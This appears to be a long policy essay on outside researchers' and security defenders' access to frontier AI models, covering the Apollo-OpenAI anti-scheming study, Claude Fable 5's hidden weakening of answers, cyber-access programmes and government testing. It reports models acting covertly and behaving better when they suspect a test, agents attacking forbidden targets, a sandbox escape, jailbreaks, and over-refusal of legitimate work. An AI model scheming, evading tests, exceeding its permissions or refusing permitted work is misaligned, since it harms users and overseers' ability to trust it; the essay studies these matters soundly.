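With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen compared researcher access at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They read the companies' policies, interviewed researchers in March and April 2024, and updated the comparison that August. They found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited them. None of the companies shared information about how people used its models, and the leading ones kept their training data private. Harrington and Vermeulen made seven recommendations to companies and one to governments.

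| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Subsidised API access | In place at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Clear moderation and appeals, with a fast track for researchers | Partial: OpenAI sends suspended researchers to its help centre |
| Comprehensive safe harbours and disclosure policies | Partial: more legal protection, little against suspension |
| Clear and stable model versions | Uneven, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed |
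| Enough access to models and data through a structured programme | Mostly limited to partners who negotiate it |
| Crowdsourced data, including on how people use models | No clear adoption, though OpenAI publishes some usage figures |
| Transparency reports | Partial: developers publish long system cards |
| An independent body that runs researcher access | Not for deeper access |

Subsidised access is the most widely adopted recommendation, although Google had no such programme in the 2024 comparison. It is also the easiest for a company to accept, since credits cost the company less than their list price, bring in users and reveal nothing new about the model.

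The United States had a partial model for the independent body. Its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, then a pilot, distributed computing power and credits that companies had donated. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic gave credits too, but not for research on model safety. The scheme let someone other than the developer choose the researchers, but it didn't give those researchers deeper access to the models.

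Longer documents have not always made results easier to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal test software or on settings that the public API didn't offer. Simula considered this common across the industry and thought Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

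### What Apollo Research and OpenAI could do together

A September 2025 study shows what researchers can do when a developer cooperates. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training can stop a model from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The researchers used such actions as a proxy for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing in order to pursue its own goal.

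The team trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The principles prohibited deceiving people and acting covertly. The researchers compared these versions with the originals on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 test environments that differed from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

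An outsider with $1,000 in credits could have run some of these tests on the public models. But the study also required retraining the models and reading their raw chains of thought, which revealed a serious problem with the result. The models often wrote that they might be in an alignment test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more likely.

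Some of the improvement could therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If training raises the share of runs in which it suspects a test from 20% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 4.6%, even though the model is no more honest in either situation. Awareness alone probably can't explain a thirtyfold drop, because the share of runs without suspicion would also have to shrink about thirtyfold. But the researchers could not say how much of the drop would persist outside tests, and without the raw reasoning they might have accepted 0.4% as the real rate.

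Apollo Research later placed staff inside OpenAI. Few outside groups can negotiate a similar arrangement, and a developer has little reason to retrain a model for everyone who asks.

### The argument that outsiders are falling behind

By the summer of 2026, some safety researchers worried as much about using the best models as about studying them. The essay *Model access for third-parties*, from late June, argues that company staff may soon have much better AI assistance than the outsiders trying to check their work. The outsiders include evaluators, academics, grantmakers and people who build defences against misuse. The essay sets out five ways in which a gap could open, starting with the one its author expects to matter most:

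- A company may never release its best model, or may offer it only to partners such as the military.
- It may release the model months after its own staff started using it.
- It may add safeguards that block outsiders' work but not the staff's.
- Outsiders may be unable to afford enough use of the model, or may hit rate limits.
- Staff may get better results through fine-tuning and other techniques that outsiders can't use.

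The argument about delay depends on how fast AI progress speeds up. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best model at time T accelerates research. If outsiders get each model after a delay d, the staff's advantage is

U(T) / U(T − d).

If U grows exponentially at a rate g, this ratio stays constant at e^(gd). If the growth rate keeps rising, the same delay produces an ever larger gap. The essay illustrates this with a forecast in which AI makes software research 9 times faster in late 2028, 84 times faster in February 2029 and 1,700 times faster in May 2029. A three-month delay would then leave outsiders 9 times slower than staff in February and 20 times slower in May.

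The mathematics is right, but the numbers come from one forecast of very rapid progress. The author also expects the numbers to overstate the gap, since AI would help much of the outsiders' work less than it helps software research. The prediction about withheld models is also uncertain. The author guessed that companies would soon release models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos, and gave perhaps a 10% chance that this generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. One commenter asked how companies would keep their revenue growing if they stopped selling better models. The need for revenue growth seems a strong reason to expect further releases, though not necessarily prompt ones.

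Another commenter distinguished using AI to do research from doing research on AI. For the first, an outsider may need only the same model that insiders use and enough credits. For the second, they need fine-tuning, access to the model's internals, and the ability to write the start of its answer. A company could therefore support one kind of research without supporting the other.

The author did not expect safeguards to matter much, partly because outside researchers did not seem to be complaining about refusals, but several commenters then complained about them.

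### Claude Fable 5 as a test case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Outside safety researchers who wanted to use the strongest released model therefore generally had to use Fable 5.

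According to Fable's system card, the model would deliberately give weaker answers to users who asked for help developing advanced language models, without telling them. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations, or switching on a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests.

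Hidden weakening is particularly bad for evaluation because a tester can count refusals but may take a poor answer as evidence that the model is incapable. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. His objection closely matches the concern in the essay about safeguards that don't bind staff.

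Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". From then on, flagged requests would visibly go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would see the reason for a refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that it had wanted to release the model quickly. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms.

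Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two reasons: Anthropic's terms forbid using its models to build competing AI systems, and the company didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States. The first reason is commercial, so the restriction is not purely a safety measure.

Visible safeguards interfered with independent tests too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, describes how four organisations dealt with them:

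| Tester | What happened | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8 | It published a blended score, which ranked first |
| Vals AI | Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | On a graduate science test, 93% with Opus filling in and 56% with refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through | It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where Opus took over |
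| ARC Prize Foundation | Anthropic required 30-day storage of prompts and answers | It withheld its verified tests to protect its secret questions |

The validity of these tests depends on what they were supposed to measure. Vals AI's lower score is a fair measure for a customer who needs help with science, because refusals affect how well the product works for them. For an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, however, a refusal is missing data. The storage rule was a separate problem, because changing the safeguards would not have persuaded the ARC Prize Foundation to hand over its questions.

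Anthropic apologised in response to the general outcry over secrecy, but the apology did not resolve these measurement problems. The company did acknowledge that its safeguards blocked some harmless requests and said it was working to block fewer of them.

The specialist evaluators gave only a partial account of their access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone who was asked about Apollo Research's access replied that Apollo did not have Fable without the strict classifiers for AI research. A METR employee who develops evaluation methods but doesn't run the evaluations would not say what access METR had, but wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Another commenter suggested that evaluators might keep special access quiet to avoid attracting hackers, or to keep other groups from sending requests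 to the companies. Others objected that an evaluator should be able to tell the public when it lacks the access it needs.

Ordinary researchers' experiences varied. One found that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. Another had used about 2 million tokens studying the internals of small language models without trouble. A researcher at Forethought, which studies how AI might change society, said Fable often blocked strategy work that involved only reading and thinking.

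These are only a few anecdotes, but together with the benchmark results they show that safeguards already put outsiders at some disadvantage, contrary to the guess in the essay. The size of that disadvantage is less clear, because a researcher whom Fable refused could still use Opus 4.8. Security teams could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for looser restrictions on cyber work, but a commenter who listed those programmes knew of no equivalent for AI research.

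## Claude Mythos and trusted cyber access: models for vetted defenders

Developers now loosen safeguards for far more security teams than for safety researchers. To prove that a flaw in a program is real, a defender often has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A criminal would ask a model for the same code, so a safeguard based only on the request blocks both. By August 2026, many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by also checking who is making the request.

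### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, including open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that such models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic expected this ability to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use it safely, and did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release.

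Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

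Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. The others were the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for all these organisations, which would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, the full $100 million would come to $2 million each, or 2,000 times the company's standard grant to a safety researcher.

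Partners could scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in code and in finished programs, secure their devices, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. Partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Their reporting duties were lighter than those of OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners, who had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks.

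In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

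### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic picked Glasswing's members, but security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. At first, the program loosened safeguards only on public models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic extended it to Mythos models, divided it into three tiers, and said that Glasswing's members would move into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms.

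| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of competence, such as certified testers or an accreditation | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the middle tier blocks |
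| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

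These checks establish who the applicant is and whether the stated purpose is plausible, but not how the applicant will later use the model. By default, Anthropic therefore keeps participants' data and has people review what its automated monitors flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

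An attacker who can't pass the checks might steal the account of someone who has, so participants must also follow security rules, such as replacing API keys at least every seven days. They need separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic currently doesn't approve products that let a client prompt the model directly.

The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards. The restrictions on AI research that affected Claude Fable 5 still apply to a vetted security team that also studies how to train language models.

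### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals much earlier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then in April added tiers for people willing to prove they worked as defenders. Those in the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI was expanding from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

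Trusted Access for Cyber is now the vetting system within a larger programme, Daybreak. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to perform security tasks and to refuse less.

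OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference here, because Sol itself had learned to refuse such requests. Daybreak Blue is for less extreme work, such as reviewing code or checking a patch. The Red model did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to the Red model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

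OpenAI controls access to both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Since 1 September, it has required individuals to use hardware security keys. A company's answers on the application form, including its stated purpose, become part of its contract with OpenAI.

### Astra, a model rated Critical

OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from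 only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but restrict its advanced hacking abilities. A small group of "alpha testers" would get those abilities first, and Daybreak Blue customers would get them next. The testers included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The company would watch how the model performed with this group before giving more people access. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI can undo a stage by closing accounts.

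For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more. On a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. That still leaves an 8.5% chance per attempt. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards would block some of them, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also looks at the account. Monitors have ten chances to detect someone who sends ten jailbreaks, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI expected these safeguards to hinder legitimate defenders at first.

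Vetting users does not stop a model from breaking into systems on its own. Agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations had already done this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test that gave models similar opportunities. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised, and it applies them to ordinary customers as well.

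### Counting the fixes

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that after one month, most of Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of these results because partners keep unfixed flaws in their products secret.

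Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because a public dashboard counts the flaws its models have found and how many have been reported and patched (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) preserved two of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
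| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic can safely publish the details, the entry shows a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text of the finding. After that, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the details.

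Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through this ledger in November and got a lower figure. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The rest of the 7,349 entries were duplicates, withdrawn findings, or flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all 37,966 findings, but that comparison is unfair to the maintainers because it includes flaws they had not been told about.

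Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed". The two methods show very different trends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows just 15 more fixes since September. Over the same period, Anthropic's own count rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so fixing, though slow, had probably not stalled.

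Both counts leave out what partners fixed in their own products, so neither measures Glasswing as a whole. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which Cornelißen thinks partly explains its sharp tone.

Garrity separately found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and evidence that attackers had used only two of them. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger, but it is weak evidence because attackers should rarely be able to use a flaw that defenders found and patched first.

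### Why fixing is slower than finding

A developer can find more flaws by paying for more copies of the model. Someone then has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already reported it and write to the maintainer. The maintainer has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it before they are any safer. People do most of this work, and for open-source software many of them are volunteers.

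Anthropic gives much the same explanation. It pays six outside security firms to check findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report the rest. Some maintainers had also asked it to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

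In May, Anthropic also pointed out that maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, and that it had probably missed some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. The first explanation no longer applies, because the 90 days for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 60% of the flaws would still be unpatched in November, less any reports that turned out to be duplicates or mistakes. At the recent pace of around 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the reports they already have.

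Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to projects that ask for them, without human review. Maintainers no longer wait for Anthropic to check the findings, but they have to do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

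Anthropic's reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, show how much work this can create. Curl's maintainers published 34 of them. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of true findings doesn't contradict these results, because it covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing.

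Duplicate reports also waste time. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many of its bug reports duplicated one another (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password found that models often patch vulnerabilities badly. They had verified access at both developers and asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, serious flaws, varying the instructions and the tools. Few patches closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and deliberately hard, so models may do much better on routine flaws.

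Companies fixing their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that uses a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because these customers do not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service that does this for every finding, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

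### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving defenders "a head start". The argument is that attackers will eventually have models as good as Mythos, so defenders should use the time before then to fix the flaws those models would find.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose attackers get a comparable model L months after defenders do, and a defender needs D months to get from finding a flaw to installing the patch. Only flaws found in the first

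L − D

months are closed in time. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Counting from April, the early end of that forecast gives a head start of about eight months. A company that needs one month to fix a flaw can use seven of them, while one that needs six can use only two. For open-source maintainers, the more serious limit is the number of patches they can produce. At 100 a month, they would fix about 800 flaws in eight months, however early the model found them.

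OpenAI had caught up less than five months after Glasswing began, when it rated Astra Critical. Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities too. They will lose it when attackers get the ability without such controls, whether from an open model, a careless developer or a reliable jailbreak. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, to the public nine weeks after Glasswing began. Since then, part of the defenders' advantage has depended on Fable's safeguards continuing to work.

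The argument seems sound for large companies that can patch their own products. It is much weaker for software with a large backlog of unfixed flaws, since attackers who get a similar model will be able to find many of them. The programme has still helped wherever a patch was released.

### Who was left out, and who profited

Choosing organisations whose failure would affect 100 million people makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few participants. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the hospital never uses Mythos. But it still has to install the update, and it gets no help with software that only it uses.

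Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Independent researchers and other individuals could apply for Mythos models through the verification programme from October, six months after the first partners got access. The new arrangement is much fairer to them. A small testing firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference.

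OpenAI argued in April that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to remain concentrated, so trusted defenders across society should have it too. Wide access gets more people working on defence, but each additional user adds an account that must be monitored and could be stolen. Anthropic has moved towards the same view, writing in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

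Foreign users' access depends on the US government as well as Anthropic. The June expansion reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But federal restrictions interrupted access to Mythos 5 the same month, and the US government helps vet everyone who applies for the top tier. A foreign electricity company that builds its defences around these models has to accept the risk that a US decision will interrupt its access.

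Early access is also valuable to companies that sell security. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among Glasswing's first partners, and their smaller competitors mostly were not. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. It lets approved partners build its cyber models into their products and services. Even admission to Anthropic's verification programme can attract publicity, as when *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the security company's admission.

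This doesn't make the choice of partners wrong, since the companies that protect the most customers are often the biggest sellers, but it does give Anthropic and OpenAI considerable power over another industry. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. By October, Anthropic was still deciding applications itself, with the government's help for the top tier.

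### What security customers learn that researchers might not

Security customers use these models on large amounts of real code, and other people then have to act on the results. This exposes errors a benchmark can miss, such as inflated severity ratings. Garrity compared ratings in the ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of its own findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

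Customers also find out where safeguards block legitimate work. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. A safety researcher trying to get harmful answers out of a model would be unlikely to notice this problem. But customers want fewer refusals, so a developer that listened only to them would learn much more about safeguards that are too strict than about ones that are too weak.

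Glasswing's partners were looking for flaws in software, not in Mythos. If the model exceeded its instructions during a scan, a partner might stop it, repair the damage and carry on without measuring how often this happened. A research programme would repeat the task under controlled conditions and count the failures. It would also publish the number of attempts, which customers seldom do.

Much of what customers learn therefore stays with them and the developer. Glasswing's partners promised only to share what they could with one another. Anthropic's ledger is a partial exception, and VulnCheck credited the company as the first to disclose enough for outsiders to examine. Another is the 1Password study, whose researchers used customer access to publish unflattering results about both developers' models.

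## Government testing and government-approved partners

Anthropic and OpenAI picked most of these security customers themselves. In the summer of 2026, the US government began to take part in choosing them. By then it had been testing models for almost two years under voluntary agreements with developers.

### Voluntary agreements with two institutes

Britain opened the first government institute for testing AI models in November 2023, building on its Frontier AI Taskforce. The United States soon set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither could order a company to hand over a model, so they had to negotiate for access.

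The US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

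According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their public release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they couldn't share with a company or a university. METR and Apollo Research can't easily match this advantage, but it also means that much of the work will stay secret.

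CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't list them or give any results. The stated aims are to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. A developer could therefore receive a worrying result and release the model anyway, and the public might never learn of the result.

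The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was more visible. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. After six hours, the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests.

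OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version itself. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The Alignment Research Center had a similar problem three years earlier, when it never received the final version of GPT-4. Government testers had far more staff and expertise, but they still depended on the developer for what they could test and when.

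### An order, a shutdown and a limited release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model was covered, the developer could give the government access to it for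 up to 30 days and work with officials to select the trusted partners who would get it next.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release "to other trusted partners", although news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The order also ruled out its use to create a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released.

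Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

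Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, but released them only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Associated Press went further, describing them as customers approved by the administration. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named them.

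Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter didn't mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, then, some customers could use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the one with stronger safeguards. This would make sense if officials feared that strangers would get around Fable's safeguards, because a short list of known organisations was a smaller risk than hundreds of millions of users.

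The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5, and wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to the rest of Project Glasswing's partners, in the United States and abroad. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

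### The security case and its critics

Anthropic itself had warned in April about Mythos's hacking ability, which gave officials a serious reason to act. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of advisers on science and technology, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought the company had alarmed people but agreed that there was some truth in the warning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI.

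Because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, a reliable way around those safeguards might give anyone with an account something close to Mythos 5. A government that suspected such a workaround existed could reasonably decide to switch the model off before investigating, since a company can restore a hosted model within hours but can't undo a successful attack.

The case for the directive rests on weak evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only a verbal account of a possible jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

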